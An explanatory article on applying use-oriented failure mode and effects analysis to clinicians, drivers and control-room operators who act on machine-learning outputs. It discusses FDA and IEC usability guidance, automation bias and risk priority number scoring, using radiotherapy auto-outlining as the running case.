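# Use FMEA for people acting on machine-learning outputs

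## Use errors, failure modes and model outputs

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a safety engineering method for working out in advance how a system can go wrong. A team goes through the system piece by piece and records in a table how each piece could fail, what might cause the failure, what effects it would have and what guards against it. The US armed forces set out a procedure for it in 1949, NASA contractors had their own versions by the early 1960s, and car manufacturers adopted it in the 1970s.

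A use FMEA has the same table as an ordinary FMEA, but each row is an error that a person could make in using the product. The practice developed around medical devices such as glucose meters and injectors, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has referred manufacturers to it since at least 2000. Analysts now also apply it to people who act on a machine-learning model's output, meaning whatever the model presents to its user, such as a label, an outline, an alert, a score or a steering action.

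### What one row contains

One FMEA row covers a rubber ring that seals two hydraulic channels in an aircraft's brakes from each other. The failure mode, or the way the part fails, is a leak from one channel into the other. The row lists two possible causes, which are that the ring has lost its shape over time or that someone damaged its surface during assembly. The listed effects are that the main brake hose loses pressure, so the left wheel does not brake, so the aircraft slows badly on the runway and drifts to one side. The remaining cells give the severity (catastrophic), the probability (occasional), how anyone would find out (a low-pressure message from the flight computer) and what the engineers should do about it (add an independent brake channel).

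FMEA is a "bottom-up" method, in which the analyst starts from one small failure and works out its effect on the whole system. Fault tree analysis is "top-down" and starts from the accident. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) applies this distinction to device use, where a fault tree begins with a hazard and an FMEA begins with what the user does and explores the possible consequences. An FMEA can only be as complete as the list it starts from, so the FDA recommends that a mixed team write it, for instance a patient or clinician who knows the device, a design engineer and a specialist in how people interact with equipment. The FDA also wants manufacturers to watch people use the device in simulation afterwards, because use errors often surprise the analysts.

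In a use FMEA, the analyst lists tasks in the first column and supposes that someone does one wrongly or skips it while the device works properly. The first column of a design FMEA lists components instead, and the analyst supposes that one of them fails. Kaye and Crowley (2000) complained in *Medical Device Use-Safety*, guidance that the FDA has since replaced, that designers considered relatively few user actions. They cited research suggesting that hazards from use might be far more frequent and more serious than hazards from device failure.

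An FMEA typically assumes, for simplicity, that only one thing fails at a time and that all inputs to the item under study are as they should be. These assumptions are sensible for a brake seal, but they become awkward when the input to a user's task is a model output that may be wrong.

### From user error to use error

Specialists write "use error" where most people would say "user error". William Hyman, a biomedical engineer, proposed the change in 1995 in "The Issue Is 'Use,' Not 'User,' Error", published in the trade magazine *Medical Device & Diagnostic Industry*. He wanted device makers to look at usability instead of blaming users for problems. John Bethune, who edited the magazine at the time, recalled the episode twenty years later in *24×7*, a magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment. He thought the habit of blaming users had outlasted the new term. The distinction matters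 in practice because when a poor design invites a mistake, other users may make it too, as the FDA tells hospitals in *Human Factors*, its advice on incident reports.

The FDA defines a use error as a user's action or inaction that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result that the user did not expect, that device failure alone did not cause, and that harmed someone or could have. The definition excludes sabotage and reckless use as "abnormal use" because interface design cannot reasonably control them.

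A critical task is one that could cause harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. How serious that harm must be depends on the product. For an ordinary medical device, it must be serious, as Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explained to manufacturers for the FDA's human factors team in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*. For a drug combined with a device, any harm counts, including compromised care, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024).

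A knowledge task requires the user to understand information, such as how to store an injector according to its leaflet. Understanding is hard to observe, so testers usually check it with questions. A risk control is any measure the manufacturer takes to reduce a risk. The FDA ranks risk controls in the order given by ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. A design that is safe in itself comes first, then protective measures in the product, and then information such as labels, with training where appropriate.

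### The method on an autoinjector

An appendix to the 2024 draft has two sample rows for an imaginary autoinjector, a pen patients use to inject themselves. The rows are slightly shortened below.

| Task | Possible use error | Potential harm | Critical task | Risk control | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull off the pen cap | User does not pull off the cap at first | Delay, with no significant clinical effect, since timing matters little for this drug | No | Ridged cap that needs a pull of 1–2 newtons; diagram in the instructions | Validation study, scenario 1, task 1 |
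| Press the green button to the injection site and hold for 10 seconds | User holds the button for less than 10 seconds | Underdose, which may weaken control of symptoms even after a single error | Yes | Instruction to press and hold until a click sounds | Validation study, scenario 1, task 4 |

In the second row, no part of the injector has failed, yet the patient still gets too little medicine. The cap controls the harmless error, but preventing the dangerous one depends mostly on a line in the instructions and on the patient listening for the click. An engineer following the ISO 14971 order would look for a pen that delivers the full dose even if the patient lets go early. Kaye and Crowley recorded a similar change in glucose monitors. Users of early models had to time a chemical reaction themselves and did it badly, until later models timed it for them.

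The FDA calls a table like this a use-related risk analysis (URRA). A use FMEA is one way to build it, and Fiala and Maiorana name FMEA among the analyses that feed into it. Their version for ordinary devices adds a column for the hazardous situation, the circumstance in which someone is exposed to the hazard. Many use FMEAs also include numerical scores, but the autoinjector example does not.

The table draws on two standards. ISO 14971 covers every kind of device risk and defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. IEC 62366-1 covers usability engineering, which IEC (2015) describes as a process for analysing, specifying, developing and evaluating usability as it relates to safety. The process covers both correct use and use errors. An amendment, IEC (2020), ties IEC 62366-1 to the 2019 edition of ISO 14971. Roughly, the table's rows come from usability engineering,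 and the manufacturer decides under risk management which of the remaining risks are acceptable.

### When the user acts on a model output

A radiotherapy clinic might use a machine-learning model to outline the tumour and the healthy organs around it on each slice of a patient's scan. A clinician checks the outlines, corrects them where needed and approves them. Planning software then works out a treatment that delivers the prescribed dose inside the tumour outline and limits the dose to the organs. If the approved tumour outline stops a centimetre short, the missing strip of tumour may get too little radiation, even though the dose figures for the outlined volume will look fine.

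A driver using a lane-keeping system and an operator in a control room are in a similar position. The driver watches while the system steers the car between the road markings, and stays ready to take over. The operator works down a list of alarms that a model has ranked by urgency, so a serious alarm near the bottom may wait a long time for attention.

The model produces an outline for almost any scan, and some of these outlines will be poor even when the software runs exactly as its developers built it. Kaye and Crowley described an older, related problem in which a home user calibrates a testing device incorrectly, carries out every later step properly and then makes a health decision based on an inaccurate result. The analyst can trace that result to the calibration step and write the FMEA row there. A clinician who receives a poor outline has made no earlier mistake, and the only apparent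 user action is approving it.

Approving the wrong outline probably counts as a use error under the FDA's definition. The manufacturer expected the clinician to correct the outline, the clinician expected a sound plan, and the result could do harm. The definition excludes only results caused solely by device failure, so the approval can qualify even if the wrong outline is itself a device failure, because a person reviewed it and let it through. Under-reliance, which means disregarding a correct output, can also qualify, for instance when the clinician redraws a good outline and makes it worse. Hyman's concern applies to rows for these errors, where analysts may be tempted to fill the risk-control cell with an instruction to check carefully. Such an instruction puts the burden back on the user and ranks last in ISO 14971's order of risk controls.

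The error may also be invisible on the screen. A patient who lets go of the injector too early at least hears no click, whereas a wrong outline can have the same colour and smooth edge as a right one. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA traces use-related hazards to interfaces that lead people to misperceive, misread or misinterpret information from the device, or fail to act on it. But a clinician can read the display correctly and still approve the short outline, because the display itself is wrong.

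An example from Fiala and Maiorana raises the same difficulty. A manufacturer changes the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions but leaves the interface alone. For that change, the FDA recommends submitting only a conclusion and a high-level summary on human factors, though the manufacturer must still manage risk. But if the new algorithm misses different lesions from the old one, the physician can make different mistakes even with the same screen layout.

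The clinician's work with the outlines is also nearly all reading, interpreting and deciding what to do next, and the physical part is a mouse click. Kaye and Crowley's task list for a glucose meter put all the thinking into its last line, where the user reads, interprets and acts on the displayed value. By 2016 the FDA had split that line into three separate tasks, out of seven in total.

Judgement is hard to record as a row in an FMEA table. An observer with a stopwatch can tell whether a patient held a button for 10 seconds, but when a clinician approves a model's output, the same click can be correct on one scan and an error on the next. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, pointed out in 1983 that "human error" refers to an outcome, not a cause, and that people tend to apply the label when the results are painful. Treating the approval as a knowledge task helps only a little, because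 questions can establish that the clinician knows the model is fallible, but not that they would notice the fault on a particular slice.

An earlier edition of the usability standard excluded clinical decision-making relating to the use of a device from its scope, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the European version, *EN 62366:2008* (2008). Approving an outline is both use of a device and a clinical decision.

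Three patterns of error matter most for people in these positions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or miss what it did not flag, instead of checking for oneself, as when the clinician approves the short outline after a glance. Misread confidence is taking a model's confidence score to mean something it does not, as when the operator reads a score of 90% as the chance of an accident, when it is only the model's estimate of how likely the alarm is to be genuine. Mode confusion is believing that a system is in one operating state when it is in another, as when the driver thinks lane keeping is still steering after it has switched off.

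An analyst can easily give automation bias, misread confidence and mode confusion each a row in a use FMEA, such as "clinician approves wrong outline", severe harm, critical task. But the row may not include information a designer needs, such as why a careful clinician would do this, how often it happens and which safeguard would change it. Capturing that information may require other methods.

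## Listing the tasks and the ways users can go wrong

Before writing any rows, the analyst needs to establish who the users are, where they work and how they use the model's output. The FDA asks manufacturers to record users' abilities, experience and training, along with conditions such as poor light, noise and clutter. In the radiotherapy case, the entry might describe a cancer specialist with two hours' training on the outlining software, who reviews outlines at a shared workstation between appointments. A trainee who covers for the specialist in the evening is a different user and may make different mistakes.

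People are easy to leave out at this stage. German UPA's *Usability aus Sicht einer benannten Stelle* (2026) is a set of slides giving the view of a notified body, an organisation that assesses medical devices for sale in the European Union. According to the slides, some manufacturers' evaluations omit a whole phase of use, such as servicing, along with the technicians who do it. Others omit special cases such as responding to alarms. A task list for the outlining software might leave out the physicist who chooses which organs the model outlines and the IT staff who install a new version.

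### The role of the output

The analyst also needs to know whether the user sees the model's output before or after forming a view. In the running case the model is the first reader, meaning it draws the outline and the clinician reviews it. The clinician may never form an independent view of where the tumour ends. If the model were a second reader, the clinician would draw an outline first and the software would then flag any differences. The clinician could still go wrong by abandoning a correct outline after a flag, or by taking the absence of flags as confirmation.

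In triage, the model's output sets the order in which a person looks at items, as with the operator's ranked alarms. The typical error is that the person never reaches an item that mattered. In supervised control, such as lane keeping, the model acts unless the driver intervenes, so a driver who does nothing has in effect accepted the output.

In *UX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte*, a talk on the usability of AI medical devices, Engler (2026) distinguishes three types of interaction, in which the software presents a result, works one out in dialogue with the user, or partly controls a physical process. Outlines and ranked alarms are results, and lane keeping is control. Tasks are hardest to list for dialogue. A symptom checker built on a language model responds differently each time, so testers cannot rely on a planned scenario to produce the same response, and an analyst cannot list in advance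 exactly what the user will face.

### Perceiving, judging and acting

After settling the role, the analyst breaks the work into tasks. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends examining what the user must perceive, work out and physically do in each task. Usability engineers working under IEC 62366-1 use the same split into perception, cognition and action. The table below applies it to the clinician, with one possible error in each cell.

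| Step | Perceiving | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the scan and its outlines | Does not notice that the outlines belong to an older scan | Assumes that the older scan is close enough | Opens the wrong patient's record |
| Compare the tumour outline with the scan | Scrolls past the lowest slices without looking | Takes the lower end of the tumour for normal tissue | Sets a contrast level that hides the tumour's edge |
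| Correct the outline | Does not see that the correction applied to one slice only | Extends the outline by too little | Lets the drawing tool slip and cuts into a good outline |
| Approve | Does not notice that one organ has no outline | Believes that a colleague has already checked the set | Approves the whole set when meaning to approve one organ |

The errors in the acting column resemble those in any use FMEA. *Never repeat yourself* (Engler, 2023) gives a dialysis example in which a nurse does not press the tubing far enough into a pump. Its table has a column for the system's response between the task and error columns. For a model, the analyst can use that column to record what the model put on the screen. Without that record, "clinician approves the outline" could describe either good practice or a dangerous mistake.

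In the 2026 talk, Engler points out that device makers have traditionally worked hard to make their products' processing predictable, and that they can no longer rely on this with machine learning. The manufacturer of an outlining model cannot predict how good the outline will be for the next patient, although the model will usually draw the same outline if it receives the same scan twice. Engler also says that many causes of use errors lie in the user's thinking.

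For each error, the analyst then asks what circumstances might cause it, what harm might follow and how a designer might prevent or limit that harm. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA also wants manufacturers to consider what happens if the user repeats the error, since repetition can make a harmless error harmful. This is more serious in radiotherapy because patients often receive many sessions of treatment from a single plan. A clinician who approves an outline that is too short may cause an underdose at every session until someone notices.

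### Prompts for finding errors

The FDA describes a user leaving out a task as the simplest use error to identify. Analysts need some help identifying the others, and several sets of prompts exist for this.

The terms "omission" and "commission" have different meanings in ordinary task analysis and in research on automation. In task analysis, an omission is a skipped step and a commission is a step done wrongly. In automation research, as *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* explains, an omission error means failing to act because the automation was silent, while a commission error means following a wrong recommendation. A clinician who examines every slice but overlooks a diseased lymph node that the model did not outline has skipped no step, yet has made an omission error in the automation sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in settings such as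 aviation that found both kinds of automation error.

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, dates from the 1980s and is more detailed. The analyst labels each step as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection, and goes through a short list of errors for that class. A check can be missing, incomplete or badly timed, or the user can make the right check on the wrong object. This list is useful because much of the clinician's work consists of checks. It leads the analyst to ask whether the clinician might compare the right outline with the wrong scan, an error that people thinking only about the quality of outlines could easily miss.

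ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the system's design is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It distinguishes direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway system on a city street, from indirect misuse, such as looking away for long periods while the car steers, which leaves the driver less able to recover. Analysts can use its prompts to consider whether a driver might misunderstand the system, misjudge the situation, make a slip, or deliberately do something the manufacturer did not intend.

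| Prompt | A clinician row that it helps to find | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Omission and commission, as in automation research | Overlooks a diseased node that the model did not outline | Spoiling or discarding a correct outline |
| SHERPA | Compares the right outline with the wrong scan | A complete check that still does not reveal the fault |
| Perception, cognition, action | Sees the lower end of the tumour but takes it for normal tissue | Habits that develop over months of use |
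| ISO 21448 misuse | Knowingly runs a model built for adults on a child's scan | Honest failure to spot a wrong outline in normal use |

The prompts overlap, and a good analyst could find most of these rows using any one of them. The perception-cognition-action split is probably the best place to start, because it applies to every step. SHERPA is worth adding to cover the checks, and the misuse prompts are worth adding to cover what people will do once they are used to the product.

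Users make some errors because they were never told something they needed to know. According to *FDA's human factors expectations*, a summary of the FDA's guidance on AI devices by the consultancy Emergo by UL, the risk analysis should consider information that is missing, unclear, misunderstood or misused. For instance, a clinician who doesn't know that the model never outlines lymph nodes may take an unmarked area on the scan as a sign that nothing is wrong there.

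Other errors have causes beyond the screen's design. In *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, Strigini and Gadala (2020) looked for further explanations of examples in the guidance that accompanies IEC 62366-1. In one example, a user disregards a battery warning, and the guidance attributes this to a symbol that was not prominent enough. Strigini and Gadala suggest that earlier warnings may have taught the user to ignore it, in which case a more prominent symbol could make matters worse. They want designers to ask whether a device encourages unnecessary interventions and whether it helps when people most need help. An outlining model that performs well on easy tumours and badly on ambiguous ones would give little help where users most need it.

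### A grid of outputs and responses

Most of these prompts start from the user's task. It also helps to pair each possible state of the output with each possible user response. An output can be right, a false alarm, a miss, outside the model's scope, or absent. The user can accept, reject, alter or ignore it.

In the running case, a false alarm is healthy tissue inside the tumour outline, and a miss is tumour left outside it. An output is outside the model's scope if the developers did not build the model for that kind of scan, such as a scan of a patient with a metal implant when the training data included no such scans. Rejecting means deleting the draft outline and drawing a new one. Ignoring means leaving the draft in the system unreviewed.

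| Output | Accept | Reject | Alter | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct response | Wastes time, and the new outline may be worse | Makes a good outline worse | Treatment waits |
| False alarm | Healthy tissue receives the tumour dose | Correct if the new outline is sound | Correct if the clinician removes all the healthy tissue | Treatment waits, or a planner uses the faulty draft |
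| Miss | Part of the tumour receives too little dose | Correct if the new outline covers the whole tumour | Clinician repairs one edge and leaves another short | Treatment waits, or a planner uses the faulty draft |
| Outside scope | Clinician relies on an outline of unknown quality | Usually correct | Clinician repairs the visible faults and keeps the rest | Treatment waits, or a planner uses the untested draft |
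| No output | Clinician approves a set with an organ missing, so the plan has no dose limit for it | Correct if the clinician draws the organ by hand | Clinician adapts an outline from an old scan, which no longer fits | Nobody draws the organ |

Not all twenty cells need a row, because several describe correct behaviour and most of those under "ignore" amount to delay. But the grid helps a team find errors it might overlook if it considered only accepting and rejecting, particularly those under "alter". For example, a clinician who has just corrected one edge of an outline may feel that the checking is done.

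The grid needs some adjustment for other users. For the driver, accepting and ignoring look the same, because the car steers either way. For the operator, ignoring an alarm is correct when the alarm is false, and often correct on a busy shift.

The grid doesn't record what the user thought before seeing the output. Engler discusses a 2023 scheme by Max Schemmer and colleagues that records the person's first decision, the model's advice and the final decision. It separates a person who was already wrong from one who was right and then gave way to wrong advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites research on a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up their own correct decisions for erroneous advice in 6% of cases. Engler objects that the scheme requires people to decide first without the model, which is not always possible and changes how hard they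 think. It would certainly be artificial for a clinician whose software draws first. When writing the cause of an error, the analyst can still note whether the clinician had formed a view, because someone who had none needs different help from someone who lost confidence in a good one.

### Three complete rows

The next table describes one error for each of the three users. It uses the fields of a use-related risk analysis and adds the machine-learning output and a likely cause. The numerical scores that many teams attach come later.

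| | Clinician | Driver | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Compare the tumour outline with every slice, correct it and approve it | Watch the road while lane keeping steers, and take over when needed | Choose which alarms to investigate from a ranked list |
| Model output | Outline stops a centimetre above the lower end of the tumour | Car follows an old road marking through roadworks, towards a barrier | A genuine gas leak appears near the bottom of the list |
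| Possible use error | Approves the outline without extending it | Does not take the wheel in time | Works from the top and does not open the alarm in time |
| Likely cause | Outline looks like the correct ones, and the clinician scrolls quickly through the last slices | Long uneventful drive, with attention elsewhere | Ranking has been reliable for months, and the top alarms fill the shift |
| Potential harm | Part of the tumour receives too little dose and may grow back | Collision | Fire, or staff breathe in gas |
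| Critical task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk control | Viewer opens at the two ends of the tumour; a second clinician reviews the outline before treatment | System detects roadworks and hands over early; camera checks that the driver is watching | Gas alarms stay at the top whatever the model's ranking; unopened alarms move up after a set time |
| Evaluation | Simulated review session that includes short outlines | Driving simulator, with roadworks late in a long drive | Simulated shift with a serious alarm ranked low |

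None of the risk controls is an instruction to be careful, but they vary in strength. Keeping gas alarms at the top removes the model's influence over the most dangerous cases, whereas opening the viewer at the ends of the tumour only makes the clinician more likely to look there.

### Whether accepting a wrong output is a use error

The operator in the last column started at the top of the list, as the software's makers presumably wanted. Under the FDA's definition, a use error must differ from what the manufacturer expected. If that definition applied to a control room, the operator's row might not describe a use error.

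The clinician's row has the same weakness. Approving a short outline is a use error if the manufacturer's instructions require a clinician to review every outline. If the instructions instead allow clinicians to rely on the outlines of healthy organs without review, a clinician who relies on a wrong kidney outline has done what the manufacturer expected. Any harm then comes from device failure, and the row disappears from the use FMEA. The outline and the patient's injury could be identical in both cases, but the classification depends on instructions that the manufacturer writes.

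IEC 62366-1, which Strigini and Gadala quote, defines use error somewhat more broadly. An action is a use error if it leads to a result that differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Nobody intended the kidney to receive too much radiation, so the action can be a use error even if the user followed the instructions. The IEC wording therefore makes the row easier to defend, but the manufacturer could still call the wrong outline a malfunction and deal with it elsewhere.

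Analysts can also leave a row out of the FMEA because the user knowingly acted against the proper use. IEC 62366-1 and the FDA both treat this "abnormal use" separately. Testers can identify it by asking participants afterwards whether they understood the proper use and consciously chose to act against it. Strigini and Gadala worry about cases such as a clinician who finds a monitor's alarms dangerously distracting and deliberately sets wider limits. The choice is conscious, but too many false alarms may have provoked it, and the manufacturer can address those. They think the usability process should cover such behaviour, and they are surely right.

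The same reasoning applies to a clinician who knows the instructions but skims the outlines because the last two hundred were good. Such skimming is one of the most predictable consequences of a reliable model, and calling it abnormal use would exclude it from the analysis.

The FDA's 2016 guidance includes a category for hazards that involve both use and device failure. A wrong outline that a clinician approves fits this category. The analyst can state the expected human role as an assumption at the top of the table, and keep the row whether or not the strict definition covers it. The row can then refer to the matching entry in the analysis of the model's own failures, so that neither team assumes the other has dealt with the problem.

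The analyst should also check that the role expected of the user is realistic. If a clinic allows ten minutes to check the outlines of thirty organs, the user will not review every slice carefully, even if the instructions require it.

### What two guides for AI devices add

*Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (Stangenberg, Engler, Johner and colleagues, 2024) works through IEC 62366-1 and identifies AI-specific factors that can affect safe use. The group includes people from Siemens Healthcare, Philips and Stryker. The paper is now the basis for a technical specification, IEC TS 62366-3. In the 2026 talk, Engler, one of the paper's editors, shows a version of the perception-cognition-action diagram that extends back from the screen to the model, its training data and the people who design and oversee it.

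That extension gives the analyst more places to look for causes. The doctors who drew the training outlines may have left a narrower margin around tumours than the clinic does, so a clinician there may approve model outlines that are consistently too tight without noticing anything odd. Engler also wants the specification to cover the tools used to label training data, because the people labelling it make use errors too, and those errors can reach the clinician as model outputs.

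He also suggests questions such as whether users will recognise a bias in the model, or its limits when they meet them, and how they will actually carry out human oversight. "Clinician oversees the model" is too vague to be a task. Someone has to work out which slices the clinician looks at and what would show that something was wrong.

The specification probably won't supply the whole list. BSI's *IEC 62A/1648/NP Medical devices*, the notice of the proposal, describes it as guidance without requirements. Engler says the current draft adds little to IEC 62366-1 and mainly addresses software that presents a result. It also leaves out models that keep learning during use, which the 2024 paper covered. He wants it to describe other biases besides confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), such as automation bias. An analyst who relied only on the draft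 might therefore miss users' over-reliance on the software's output, the most obvious error with this kind of software.

Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published the other guide in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026, as *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. They reviewed standards, regulatory guidance and research, and consulted clinical, regulatory and human factors experts. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), an account from the lead team's university, describes these seven risks:

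- users misunderstand outputs because the system is opaque
- users trust the system too much or too little
- automation bias
- deskilling, or the loss of skills that people no longer practise
- technostress, or strain from working with the technology
- indication creep, when people gradually use a device for purposes beyond the intended ones
- errors connected with system changes or different operating modes

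The first three mostly confirm rows that the prompts and the grid already produce. Misplaced trust and automation bias overlap, and it is simplest to treat misplaced trust as a cause and automation bias as the resulting behaviour, so that one problem does not fill two rows.

Changes to the system can introduce new user errors. If an update makes the model start including a safety margin around the tumour, a clinician who has always added one by hand may add a second and irradiate healthy tissue. Either version could be harmless to someone who had never used the other, so an analyst who examined only the new one would have no reason to list this error in the FMEA table.

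Indication creep fits the "outside scope" line of the grid, although it happens gradually. A clinic may start by using the model on the adult pelvic scans it was built for, then try it on a few unusual cases, and end up using it on everyone. Each decision may look reasonable to the person making it.

Deskilling and technostress are harder to place in the task list, because neither happens at a particular step. A clinician who has spent three years correcting a model's outlines may have become worse at noticing where a tumour ends, which makes the errors in every row that depends on the clinician's judgement more likely. The analyst can enter deskilling as a cause in those rows. Strigini and Gadala point out that a test of someone's first session with a device is unlikely to reveal such changes, and recommend studying device logs after the product is on sale. For the outlining software, the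 manufacturer could track how often clinicians alter the outlines. A falling rate could mean either that the model has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking the outlines.

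## Scoring the listed errors

A use FMEA for even a fairly simple product can run to hundreds of rows, and no manufacturer can act on all of them at once. Many teams therefore score each row and start with the highest-scoring ones.

### Three scores and their product

The usual scheme has three scores, each from 1 to 10. The severity score rates how bad the harm would be, and the occurrence score rates how often the error happens. The detection score rates how likely the error is to go unnoticed until it does harm, so a higher score is worse here too. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The team often also sets an RPN threshold above which it must address the error.

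Radiotherapy teams commonly take their scales from Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), which tied most of the scores to percentages. An occurrence score of 6 means the failure happens in fewer than 0.5% of cases. A detection score of 6 means about 5% of failures go unnoticed.

If a clinician approves a tumour outline that stops too short, the tumour may grow back, so a hypothetical team might give this error a severity score of 8. With an occurrence score of 5 and a detection score of 6, the RPN would be 240.

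### Why the multiplication is doubtful

The scores rank errors, but the steps between them are uneven. A severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4 in any definite sense, but multiplying the scores to get the RPN treats it that way. On the AAPM scale, for example, a new check that lowers a detection score from 6 to 4 cuts the share of unnoticed failures by four-fifths, from about 5% to about 1%, but lowers the RPN by only a third.

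Multiplying the three scores also treats them as interchangeable. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) lists two errors with an RPN of 72 for the same radiotherapy planning software. In one, staff do not fully understand the procedures or training material (severity 9, occurrence 8, detection 1). In the other, someone imports an old draft of a patient's plan (severity 6, occurrence 2, detection 6). The first error is more harmful and far more common, but the team expected someone to notice it almost every time. Anyone working from the RPN alone would give both errors the same priority.

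In *A Modified Failure Mode and Effects Analysis for Linear Accelerator Quality Assurance*, Jessop and Fairfoul (2025) make the same criticism of FMEAs for the machines that produce radiotherapy beams. They propose a modified method that moves high-severity failures up the table even when their RPN is low.

The range of 1 to 1,000 also suggests more precision than the method has. Three scores from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different products, and changing one score by one point can move a row far up or down the list.

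### Selecting by possible harm alone

The FDA's sample table for the autoinjector has no column for occurrence or detection, so it doesn't use this arithmetic. A task in the table can be critical even if the error seems unlikely.

MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, argues for this approach and considers RPNs outdated for use errors. An engineer can operate a switch for weeks and count how often it fails, but nobody can ask 10,000 people to program an infusion pump to count a rare slip. A small usability test will reveal some errors but not how common they are. People's guesses about the likelihood could differ by several orders of magnitude, and a wrong guess could lead a team to dismiss a dangerous error.

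There are still good reasons to keep probability. MedTech Intelligence concedes that severity without likelihood is, strictly speaking, no longer risk. Severity can also be hard to rate, since a needlestick injury may cause brief pain or a fatal infection. And severity alone sorts errors badly when most of them could be serious. Nearly every mistake with a tumour outline could leave part of the tumour underdosed, so most of the clinician's rows would be rated critical.

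Probability also enters at other stages. The FDA asks manufacturers to list the errors they can reasonably expect, which requires a view of what is likely. In one of its examples, the maker of a prefilled syringe for nurses argues that it need not submit validation study results, partly because nurses frequently perform the tasks involved. The FDA agrees. The company's argument is at least partly about likelihood, although it contains no numbers.

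MedTech Intelligence suggests considering likelihood only at the end, when the manufacturer judges the risk that remains after the controls are in place. This seems a sensible compromise for most products, but it may be too late for model outputs, because the model's error rate is one of the few things a manufacturer can measure early.

### Two analyses of the same planning tool

The Radiation Planning Assistant is a web-based tool that outlines organs and treatment targets and then plans the treatment automatically. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas developed it mainly for clinics in poorer countries. Teams at the center have carried out several FMEAs on it, so scores can be compared for one product.

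Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) analysed an early version for cervical cancer in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*. They found 68 failure modes with 113 possible causes, and three physicists agreed on scores for each cause. When the cause was a faulty algorithm, they could base the occurrence score on tests with about 500 patient scans. An algorithm that failed twice in those tests got an occurrence score of 6.

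The team then compared the RPNs under a clinic's standard checks alone with the RPNs under those checks plus an extra quality assurance programme. The programme repeated some steps with a second algorithm, compared the plan's values with expected ones and guided staff through a series of manual checks. The mean RPN fell from 91 to 68 and the highest from 504 to 315. The number of causes scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7.

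All of this improvement came from lower detection scores, which the team had set by judgement. It assumed that a very effective check would still miss 20% of the failures that had previously gone unnoticed, a moderately effective one 50%, and a somewhat effective one 80%. The lower RPNs are therefore based on a forecast of what the checks would catch.

The highest-scoring error was in finding the isocentre, the point in the body at which the beams aim. The software locates it using markers on the patient's skin, and other markers on the scan can interfere. A second automatic method lowered the detection score for this error from 8 to 5. No check improved the scores for the error that most resembles the running case, in which a physician approves a plan without reviewing it comprehensively. Its scores stayed at 3 for occurrence and 10 for both severity and detection, and its RPN of 300 moved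 from fourth place to second as those of other errors fell.

A later, larger analysis covered automated outlining as well as planning. Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021), in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, brought together physicists, physicians, radiation therapists, planners, developers and quality specialists for twenty 90-minute meetings. The group scored 290 failure modes; 164 could also happen in manual work, and 126 were specific to the automated tool. The full article is *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk* (2022). According to De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of these failures concerned editing, reviewing and uploading outlines.

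The mean RPN was 56.3 and the highest was 486. Nealon and colleagues set a threshold of 125, and 21 failure modes exceeded it. They attributed the ten highest-scoring failure modes to automation bias, operator error and software error, and most of the high-risk failures to the first two.

Their scheme thus treats automation bias as a cause, separate from ordinary operator error. This could be useful to a designer, since a clinician who trusts an outline too much needs different help from one who clicks the wrong button. But the distinction is hard to apply consistently. Nair and colleagues explain that the earlier analysis linked automation bias to a row for staff who omit a necessary physics check because they over-trust the automated plan. Their own analysis has a row for staff who skip a check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. They call this operator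 error, caused by unclear roles, and give it an RPN of 360 (8 × 5 × 9). Yet someone who assumes the software has found all the mistakes is surely relying too much on automation. The number of rows labelled "automation bias" therefore depends a good deal on who labels them.

After the 290-mode analysis, the developers removed unnecessary data entry from the interface and changed the training to stress reviewing the output. Rescoring produced a mean RPN of 33.7 and a maximum of 288. Nealon and colleagues take this as evidence that FMEA reduces risk. However, the new scores are also estimates, so lower scores do not establish that clinics will see fewer errors.

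### Seven scored errors

*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) gives the scores for seven errors from this analysis. The researchers wanted to plant errors in test cases, so they chose ones that had happened before, that they could simulate and that had a severity above 3. The table below compares the printed RPN with the actual product of the three scores.

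| Error | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Printed RPN | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic outline of the treatment target is wrong | 5 | 9 | 6 | 270 | 270 | Software error, automation bias |
| Scan cuts off part of the patient | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 | 192 | Human error |
| User enters the wrong prescription | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 | 162 | Human error |
| Point marking the edge of the treatment field is in the wrong place | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 | 150 | Human error |
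| Software misplaces the isocentre | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 | 81 | Software error |
| User approves an outline with slices missing | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 120 | Human error |
| User enters the wrong target region for a head and neck cancer | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 | 40 | Human error |

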